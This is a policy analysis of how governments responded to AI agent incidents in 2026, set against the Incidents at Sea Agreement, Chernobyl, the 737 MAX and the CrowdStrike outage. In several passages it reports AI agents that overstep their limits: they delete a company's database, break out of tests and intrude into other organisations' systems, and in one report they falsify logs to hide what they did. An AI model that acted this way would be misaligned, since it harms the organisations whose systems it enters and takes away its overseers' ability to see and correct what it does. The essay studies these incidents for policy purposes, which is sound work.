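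The people who designed the procedure also chose the cases and scored them, and nobody had an independent answer to compare the results with. The tests are better evidence of where the criteria are hard to apply than of whether the criteria give the right results.

Gomez and colleagues considered 27 possible criteria and rejected the affected sector as irrelevant to whether countries need to coordinate. Assessors would therefore treat a breach at a ministry like an equally severe breach at a shop. Officials reacted quite differently to the visa forms in October. The criteria describe when coordination would be useful, and governments may act on other grounds.

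#### PocketOS

An agent clearly caused the PocketOS deletion, and nobody had lost the ability to shut the agent down. The fourth criterion would let assessors group the deletion with similar cases, such as the one in which Yue lost her emails about two months earlier, because the team gives agents' use of tools as an example of a shared context. But the combined loss would fall well short of severe.

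The harm had also stopped spreading, and PocketOS and its customers appear to be American. The team's rule was to assume that harm is as permanent as it plausibly could be, so on the Saturday assessors would have treated three months of bookings as gone for good. They would have escalated on that basis only if the loss had consequences in other countries.

The incident comes closest to meeting the near-miss criterion, because other agents and hosting companies could easily repeat the failure. But the averted harm would have to be severe, and the permanent loss of a car-rental database probably would not qualify. The most likely result is "discard". A more alarming description might have persuaded an assessor to issue an alert, but it could not have changed the fact that no other country was involved.

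#### The Hugging Face intrusion

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, outsiders did not know whose agents were responsible. Assessors could not have confirmed that a developer was able to stop them, so the third criterion arguably required immediate escalation. After OpenAI identified the agents as its own five days later, it was less clear whether the criterion still required escalation. OpenAI could presumably switch its models off, but it had not prevented hundreds of them from joining an attack.

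If assessors decided that OpenAI had kept enough control, the later criteria would matter. Nobody had published a figure for the losses or confirmed harm in two countries, but the near-miss criterion would probably still lead to an alert because Anthropic's models had also broken out of tests.

The procedure works less well for a case with a clearer international side. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The sixth criterion counts the countries where harm occurred, and here there may have been only one. Read literally, the procedure could lead to no more than an alert when an American company's agent enters a foreign government's system. Yet the case fits the mismatch Gomez and colleagues describe, because Australia could see the damage while the company was under American jurisdiction.

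### Warships that kept bumping into each other

The strongest evidence that small harms can move diplomats is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, in the late 1960s the two countries' warships bumped into each other, their aircraft flew dangerously close, and both sides made threatening manoeuvres. A historian at the Naval War College, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, attributes these incidents to the Soviet fleet's rapid growth after the Cuban missile crisis and to the Vietnam War, which brought the two navies into the same waters.

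Most of the damage was slight. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan and suffered only minor damage. But the crew of a Soviet bomber died in May 1968 when their plane crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier, and two Soviet sailors died in November 1970 when their destroyer collided with the British carrier *Ark Royal*.

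The United States proposed talks in March 1968, before either of these fatal accidents, so it was responding to the smaller incidents. The Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, the month of the *Ark Royal* collision. The collision may have helped, although only the timing suggests it.

Naval staffs held the talks in just two nine-day sessions, in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972, and kept them away from political attention, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, an encyclopedia entry. In the main dispute, Soviet negotiators wanted to specify how close ships and aircraft could come, while the Americans wanted general rules of conduct. The Soviet side gave way on the understanding that the two sides could return to the question.

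The navies agreed to:

- avoid collisions and stay out of each other's formations
- keep surveillance ships at a safe distance
- use recognised international signals when manoeuvring near each other
- stop simulating attacks, launching objects towards the other side's ships or shining lights on their bridges
- give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft
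- report incidents through naval attachés and meet every year to review them

The agreement took effect when it was signed on 25 May 1972, according to the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas*. It was an executive agreement, which is easier to conclude than a treaty because it does not need the Senate's consent. A protocol a year later protected civilian ships from simulated attacks. In 1985 the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, although changes in the navies' deployments may also have contributed. Some close passes continued, as in 2016, when Russian jets repeatedly flew low over the American destroyer *Donald Cook*, and the two countries still disagreed about fixed distances.

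#### Why such small harms mattered

The incidents risked a battle between nuclear powers as well as dented hulls. An American commander has to judge whether an approaching aircraft intends to attack and must defend the ship if it does, so a misjudged stunt could have led to shooting. The incidents kept happening, and each navy was both an offender and a victim, so each could offer the restraint that the other wanted. President Nixon was also about to visit Moscow, where the two governments signed nearly a dozen agreements.

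| | Naval incidents | PocketOS deletion | Hugging Face intrusion | Australian portal breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | A state's armed forces | A private firm's coding agent | A developer's test agents | A developer's agent |
| Victim | The other state's armed forces | Private firms | A private company | A government |
| Recurrence | For years | Similar deletions elsewhere | Similar intrusions by another developer's models | Similar intrusions in the United States |
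| Could a state mistake it for an attack? | Yes | No | Possibly, before OpenAI identified its agents | Yes |
| Could states offer each other restraint? | Yes, directly | No | Only by controlling their companies | Only by controlling their companies |

Deleted databases resemble the naval incidents only in that they keep happening. Intrusions into government systems are more like them, because the victim cannot easily tell an agent's error from espionage. If an American developer's agent got into a Chinese ministry's network during a test, Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect the American government. VOA reported, citing Reuters, that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Similar behavior in a ministry's network would make an innocent explanation harder to believe.

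Officers on both sides treated the incidents as a practical problem of safe conduct, which is closer to the fixable-bug frame than to a public alarm. The two sides still reached an agreement, because neither navy could fix the problem by itself. Diplomats can be interested in a fixable problem if the fix requires two governments.

### Five months after Chernobyl

A large harm can move governments much faster. A reactor at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident at the International Atomic Energy Agency on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The naval agreement had taken 50 months from the American proposal to the signing.

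Under the convention, a country that has a nuclear accident must promptly notify the states that the accident may physically affect, either directly or through the agency. It must tell them what happened, when and where. The duty applies when radioactive material crosses or may cross a border and could matter for safety in another state. The convention sets no minimum for deaths or financial losses. An accident that contaminated only the country where it happened would not qualify, however bad it was.

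Two things helped besides the size of the disaster. Chernobyl had shown neighbouring governments that they lacked a warning, which the Soviet Union could easily provide in future. In 1985 the agency had also published voluntary guidelines on reporting such accidents, which gave the negotiators a starting point.

Two cases are too few to show how the speed of diplomacy depends on harm, but in both, governments settled for modest commitments. Even after Chernobyl, the quickest agreement governments could reach was the notification convention, which committed them to tell each other about accidents but did not restrict building or running reactors. The naval agreement did not limit the size of either fleet.

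### What states did in 2026

The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired a Security Council discussion of AI on 23 September 2026. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Hugging Face's Clem Delangue briefed the members. A European diplomat told Reuters that the main aim was to draw attention to the risk of AI escaping control in ways that affect the security of states. The diplomat gave the example of algorithms interacting and starting a war, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *AI leaders to brief UN*.

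Delangue did raise an agent incident, telling the Council, "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI," as quoted in Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026). He used it to argue again for open models. A UN-backed scientific panel had also cited the breach when it called for stronger protections, and Amodei asked for international reporting of serious safety incidents. However, the Council had already met on AI in 2023 and 2024, so it would quite possibly have returned to the subject without any of the summer's intrusions.

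The governments wanted different things, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported:

- The United States opposed a global regulator and wanted countries to build their own expertise and share good practice.
- China called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation.
- Britain argued that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies.
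- France wanted an international framework to regulate the technology.

President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. So a new global treaty was very unlikely, whatever AI agents had done.

#### The channel between Washington and Beijing

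Two days after the Council met, the White House announced that Trump's summit with Xi Jinping had produced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and an agreement to set up a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical, though the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. Both mention a "next exchange" in or by November, which implies that some talks had already taken place.

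Neither quoted text mentions a particular incident. Before the summit, officials had discussed a system for notifying each other of incidents "that rise to a national security level", in Reuters' words. Xi's reason was more general, that AI should always remain under human control, while Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to the AFP report in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

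The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, explained the purpose more fully at a gala in New York on 10 November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), he said the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from possible risks and prevent misunderstandings, and the channel would let each promptly warn the other of serious incidents. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) also quotes him as expecting the two countries to share methods for testing models before release. Preventing misunderstandings was also a central purpose of the naval agreement.

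On this evidence, agent incidents were part of the background but not a stated reason. The summit followed two months of news about agents breaking into other organisations, and officials who wanted an incident channel must have had some kind of incident in mind. But a channel would be just as useful for a deliberate AI-assisted cyberattack. Internal records of the negotiations could show which kind of incident worried officials more.

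The effect on agent incidents will depend on what counts as "serious", and the experts VOA interviewed disagreed. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one in Australia, if it happened in China, would qualify under Triolo's test but probably not under Chan's. The PocketOS incident would not qualify under either.

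The channel was still unfinished in mid-November. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the governments as developing it, and the reports of Bessent's speech describe plans, not a completed exchange. VOA had reported that the next round of talks would probably take place that month, around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, but it was unclear then whether the governments would hold an exchange by December.

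An agreement to consult also guarantees little. The United States and China set up a mechanism for consulting on military safety at sea in 1998, and the Federation of American Scientists judged it "evidently inadequate" after a confrontation in the South China Sea in 2009. AI faces a more basic obstacle, according to Triolo, because each government first needs a domestic system that makes its companies report serious incidents. If the first of the visa forms had gone to a Chinese ministry, Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing for about five months.

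## What this implies for larger AI failures

Companies described the deleted databases as faults they had repaired, and no law followed. Someone who expects AI agents to cause a much larger failure could conclude that officials will let companies explain that away too, because they did so with the small mishaps.

The lesson holds only if describing the small mishaps as fixable bugs prevented a reaction, and would work equally well as the harm grows. If officials instead ignored the deletion of Lemkin's database because they didn't consider one entrepreneur's recovered data their concern, we can't infer from their silence what they would do after an agent shut down a hospital.

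Even if the frame did prevent a reaction to the small mishaps, it might also be less effective after larger failures, because it works only while officials believe the company's account of the cause and the repair. Bereaved families and their lawyers have much more reason to test that account than a customer who got a refund. Officials also have more to lose by wrongly trusting the company after a large failure, since they may have to answer for the next one. But a company that faces billions in claims will spend more on defending its account, and outsiders may find a large technical failure harder to check. It isn't obvious in advance which effect is stronger.

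### How much the silence should count

Bayes' rule can show how far the lack of regulation should favour one explanation over the other. The updated odds equal the starting odds times the probability of seeing no regulation if the first explanation is true, divided by that probability if the second is true. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

This calculation assumes that the low-harm and framing explanations are equally likely at first. Under the low-harm explanation, the probability that officials stay silent after a small private mishap that its maker describes as a fixed bug is 1.0. Under the framing explanation it is 0.9, because an official may occasionally see past the description. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.11, so silence raises the probability of the low-harm explanation only from 0.50 to 0.53.

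When many people have read a hostile account of a mishap, as happened with PocketOS, silence is still very likely under the low-harm explanation, say 0.95. Under the framing explanation, silence has a probability of only 0.4, because the hostile account should often have produced a reaction. The new ratio is 2.4, which raises the odds to about 2.6 to 1.

| Evidence (all figures illustrative) | Probability under the low-harm explanation | Probability under the framing explanation | Low-harm explanation afterwards |
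|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 0.50 |
| Silence after a mishap described as a fixed bug | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Silence despite a widely read rival frame | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.73 |

The 0.4 accounts for most of the change in the estimate, and it is also the easiest number to dispute. Crane never appealed to a regulator, and most of the alarming headlines blamed only the agent. If a rival frame works only when it names someone an authority can regulate and asks for a public remedy, then silence after PocketOS was likely even if the framing explanation is right. Changing 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the final figure from 0.73 to 0.57, barely above where it started.

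Ten ordinary mishaps that drew no regulatory response are little more evidence than one, because nearly all of them involved the same agencies, the same statutes and the same reluctance to make AI rules. If they had been independent, and a lack of response had a probability of 1.0 under the low-harm explanation and 0.9 under the alternative, ten of them would have raised the probability of the low-harm explanation from 0.50 to 0.74.

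The gloomy lesson is less likely to be true than the framing explanation, because it also requires the frame to keep working on large harms. If the framing explanation has a probability of 0.27 and the frame has an even chance of working on a large harm, the probability that both are true is about 0.14. The probability that governments fail to act could still be much higher, since they might not act for many other reasons.

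### Why the October statement changes the low-harm explanation itself

The White House task force issued its October 2026 statement after an incident involving 20 visa forms that nobody processed. The incident caused almost no harm, so if the low-harm explanation were right as it stood, the statement would have been almost impossible.

Under Bayes' rule, an explanation that gives an event zero probability is ruled out if the event happens, however well it predicted earlier events. The framing explanation did not predict this event well either, because Anthropic had described the cases as minor and already dealt with. When every explanation on the list makes an event improbable, looking for a missing explanation is usually more useful than picking the least bad one.

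One possibility is that officials tolerate much less harm when the victim is a public body. Suppose the low-harm explanation's probability of 0.73 is split equally between two versions, one in which only the amount of harm counts and one in which officials stayed out because the losses were private. Suppose also that the October statement had a probability of 0.01 under the amount version, 0.3 under the private-loss version and 0.05 under the framing explanation. Updating on the statement then gives the private-loss version a probability of 0.86, the framing explanation 0.11 and the amount version 0.03.

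It is easy to make an explanation fit by revising it after the fact, so the revision needs support from other evidence. The earlier Italian and American cases provide some, but the revised explanation is also used to account for a statement that may be partly due to the task force being new.

The framing explanation may also deserve more weight, because the government's word "fraudulent" was clearly a rival frame. If the probability of the government's statement under that explanation is 0.3 instead of 0.05, the framing explanation ends at 0.42 and the private-loss version at 0.56. Either way, the version in which only the amount of harm matters remains unlikely, so a forecast of how governments will respond to a larger failure should take into account who it would hurt as well as how much.

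### The 737 MAX

Large failures outside AI are the best available test of whether the framing still has an effect as harm grows. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). A program called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, had acted on a false reading from one sensor. Boeing had not described the program in the pilots' manual.

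Boeing's description of the problem afterwards resembled the fixable-bug frame. Boeing said that a sensor had given bad data, that pilots could handle the effects with an existing procedure, and that improved software was on its way. Nine days after the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, ordered airlines to add instructions to their flight manuals. It let the aircraft keep flying, although its own analysts estimated that December that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

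An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off on 10 March 2019, before the new software was ready, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the aircraft the next day and European regulators followed. The United States grounded it on 13 March, 135 days after the first crash.

This is the strongest evidence for the gloomy lesson. The FAA had full legal power to act and knew of 189 deaths and a worrying estimate, but it accepted a promised repair as a reason to wait. A comparison with the Boeing 787 makes it more plausible that the promise made a difference. The FAA grounded the 787 in January 2013 after batteries overheated on two aircraft in nine days. Nobody had died, but the cause was unknown and Boeing had no repair to offer. The same regulator, dealing with the same manufacturer, acted faster when there was less harm but no diagnosis.

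The comparison is imperfect because airlines were flying only about 50 of the 787s, so two failures in nine days was an alarming rate. Nationality may also have mattered. The House Transportation Committee's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020) reports that eight of the 346 people who died in the two crashes were Americans, all of them on the Ethiopian flight.

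The frame did not last past the second crash. After an 18-month investigation, the committee's Democratic majority concluded that the crashes "were not the result of a singular failure, technical mistake, or mismanaged event", as quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*. Among other causes, the committee blamed production pressure and a culture of concealment at Boeing, as well as the FAA's oversight. Raw Story's *US House probe of 737 MAX finds 'disturbing pattern' of Boeing failures* (2020) reported that the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, planned a bill to change how the FAA certifies aircraft.

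Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, about 26 months after the first crash. The act requires manufacturers to disclose more about systems that can act on the controls without the pilot, and it tightens the FAA's supervision of company employees who do certification work on its behalf. A software update could not have done either. The promised fix therefore delayed these broader changes but did not prevent them, and 157 people died in a second crash before the act passed.

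### The CrowdStrike outage

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was also very large, but governments never went beyond the company's description of it. Within hours, the chief executive, George Kurtz, attributed the crashes to a defect in a single update, ruled out a cyberattack and announced that a fix was available. This description fit the fixable-bug frame almost exactly and, like OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT leak, seems to have been accurate. The company had withdrawn the update after 78 minutes, although staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

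Parametrix, which models the cost of cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had $5.4 billion in direct losses. That is more than five times the property damage that California's SB 53 treats as catastrophic. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its own loss at $500 million. Hospitals postponed operations and emergency phone lines failed in several states, so the victims were not only private firms that had chosen the software.

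At a House subcommittee hearing on 24 September 2024, CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers apologised and explained the error. Delta sued the company, and the Department of Transportation opened an investigation into Delta's treatment of stranded passengers. Congress passed no law in response, and no American agency made a new binding rule for security software.

The Department of Transportation had power over airlines but not over security software, so it investigated an airline that the outage had hurt instead of CrowdStrike, which had caused it. The FAA, by contrast, could ground Boeing's aircraft as soon as it changed its mind. Other differences between the two cases might explain the outcomes equally well. Boeing's aircraft crashed twice and killed people, while most of the damage CrowdStrike caused was reversible, and the company has not had another failure close to that scale.

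A failure can therefore cause billions in damage without leading to a new rule if it is mostly reversible, happens once and falls outside any regulator's field. An AI agent could cause such a failure, for example by deleting a large cloud service's configuration. But officials would have less reason to believe the company's account of the repair. CrowdStrike could point to a mismatch between the 21 values expected and the 20 its software supplied, whereas Anthropic took six weeks to discover that its first diagnosis of its models' intrusions was incomplete.

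### Delay and a narrower remedy

The evidence so far fits a middle position better than either explanation alone. How a failure is described may seldom decide whether governments act, but it may delay them and limit their demands to reporting and repair. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA acted within nine days, but it asked for new pages in a manual and waited for a software fix.

The task force's October demands also follow this pattern. They are roughly what a responsible company offers anyway after it admits to a bug. The task force did not ask for independent approval of models before release or for limits on what developers may test on the open internet. The day after its first meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a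 Building Block of AI Governance*).

Officials did reject the common excuse that the AI agent is to blame. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* quotes Jay Clayton, the head of the task force, on AI products that hack websites: "If your product does that, you are responsible." His statement identifies a party the government can hold to account, which headlines about rogue agents do not. But Clayton said his demands of Anthropic were help for the affected organisations, repairs to their systems and prevention of a repeat.

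#### The November recommendation on liability

In November the task force seemed to soften further. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, reported that officials at a White House meeting recommended that agencies ease their liability policies. According to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, which relayed a Bloomberg report, an unnamed official told Bloomberg that the limits on liability would last 12 months and that agencies might extend them. Bloomberg saw a shift from threats of punishment to incentives. Five weeks earlier, according to Stan, the task force had warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

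Reports differ on who would benefit from liability relief. According to Bloomberg, the aim was to get AI companies to report serious incidents. But Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* described relief for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack had overwhelmed, and CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* mentioned operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy firms. If Geller and CNA are right, a hospital that an agent broke into would have less to fear from its regulator, but the agent's developer would gain nothing. The relief would therefore hardly be a concession to companies that describe their agents' conduct as a bug.

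Even relief for developers could be sensible. American pilots who report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, and the system has given investigators many reports they would not otherwise have seen. But aviation also has a regulator that can ground an aircraft. No American agency has a comparable power to stop a developer from running an agent because it is unsafe, so by offering relief the government would give up part of the only threat it has.

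#### Evidence against the middle position

Several authorities have gone further than asking for reports. On 14 October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about a series of security incidents (PYMNTS, *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*, 2026). More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face intrusion (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*). Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about agent testing and said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". A non-profit group has sued OpenAI over the intrusion, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

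The voluntary accord of September has also become more specific. On 3 December the companies that signed it agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. External auditing goes beyond reporting and repair, although the companies can still drop the promise.

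Regulation can also be delayed for reasons other than how an incident is described. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy tried to speed a bill through the Senate that would require a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul objected, arguing that Congress did not yet understand the technology and that a broad mandate could reach search engines and medical software. His objection did not rely on any company's assurance that it had fixed a bug. He proposed a committee to study the risks instead, and Kennedy replied that another study could delay action further.

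The narrow remedies might also reflect what is easy to agree on. Governments settled for notification after Chernobyl, when nobody was calling the disaster a small fault. To separate this cause from the effect of description, one would compare events that did similar harm but were described differently. The June 2026 export controls allow a rough comparison. Officials described two of Anthropic's models as a security risk and chose a much harsher remedy than in October, when the company described unintended actions that had stopped. This supports the middle position, but the government had a ready tool in export law in June and none in October.

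### Dulled attention or a growing record

If the way incidents are described mostly delays regulation, much depends on what happens in the meantime. Small incidents may continue, and there are two opposing views of how they would affect the response to a larger one.

On the pessimistic view, repetition dulls attention. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found something like this in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage look more acceptable to the engineers. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. A seal failed in January 1986, and seven astronauts died. Officials who have read about hundreds of agents that ignored an instruction and did little damage may come to see the next incident as acceptable too.

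A record of harmless incidents is some evidence that serious ones are rare. If none of a number of independent cases ended badly, a statistical rule of thumb puts the true rate of bad endings below three divided by that number, with 95% confidence. If none of the 1,600 incidents that the Loss of Control Observatory collected in 2026 did serious harm, the rate would be below about 0.19% per incident. At July's pace of some 300 incidents a month, a rate at that limit would still mean a serious incident about every two months. The rule also assumes that future incidents resemble past ones, which is doubtful while developers keep giving agents more access and building more capable models.

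The optimistic view is that small cases build a record that people can use after a later event. The 737 MAX case supports this view. When American officials finally grounded the aircraft, they cited satellite data showing that the Ethiopian flight had climbed and dived much as the Lion Air flight had. The Lion Air crash alone had not led them to ground the aircraft, but without it they would have had no earlier flight to compare with the Ethiopian one. Crane used earlier complaints about Cursor in the same way, though no authority was paying attention.

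Hoefer argues for keeping a record, saying that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from the same facts. Companies now control most of those facts. CNA noted that developers often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. A record that relies on companies' disclosures can mislead, because it makes companies that search their own files look worse than those that do not.

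Bills can accumulate too. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) described several that members of Congress proposed after the Hugging Face intrusion. One, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". Another, the AI Kill Switch Act, would not have covered the intrusion that prompted it and was still in committee in late November. But its sponsor, Ted Lieu, joins the House Democratic leadership in January, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported. Having bills already written could matter after a larger failure, as it did after the Super Bowl broadcast.

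Both views can be right about different people. Newspaper readers may lose interest in deleted databases while lawyers at the FTC collect files on them. Over time, dulled attention should weaken the reaction to similar events, and a growing record should strengthen it. From July to October the reaction grew stronger although the harm grew smaller, which favours the growing-record view. But three months may be too short for the novelty of the subject to wear off.

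### Whether governments need a catastrophe

Many people who discuss AI risk assume that governments will do nothing serious until an AI system kills a large number of people. Others think oil spills and reactor accidents are the wrong comparisons, because politicians could wait for those disasters without risking their own lives. A loss of control over a very capable AI could kill them along with everybody else, so once they understood this they would treat it more like the threat of war. On this view, officials are mostly inattentive or misinformed, and a limited incident or a well-argued warning can correct that.

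The events of 2026 give this view some support. In June the White House acted in response to what models could do, before any agent was known to have broken into another company. By November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress, AI had become an election issue. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

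The poll asked about AI and data centres together, which weakens it as evidence. Voters also approved more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, and many voters may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than agents. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, see a mandate to address AI but say it is unclear what form the effort will take. Crowell & Moring expect bipartisan bills, but consider the scope and timing of any law uncertain with a Republican president and a Democratic Congress. President Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

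Critics of this view also doubt that an argument can have the same effect as an event. They point out that most people form beliefs about danger from vivid experience, and find it hard to learn from history and harder still to learn from predictions. Realistic scenarios and films might provide some of that vividness without the deaths.

Understanding the danger of nuclear weapons was not enough to make governments agree to control them. People who think regulation doesn't require a catastrophe often cite these weapons, because governments understood the bomb's power before anyone had detonated one. But when the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed disarmament plans at the United Nations in 1946, they could not agree on the details of inspection and enforcement. They did not sign a treaty against testing the weapons in the atmosphere until 1963, less than a year after the Cuban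 missile crisis.
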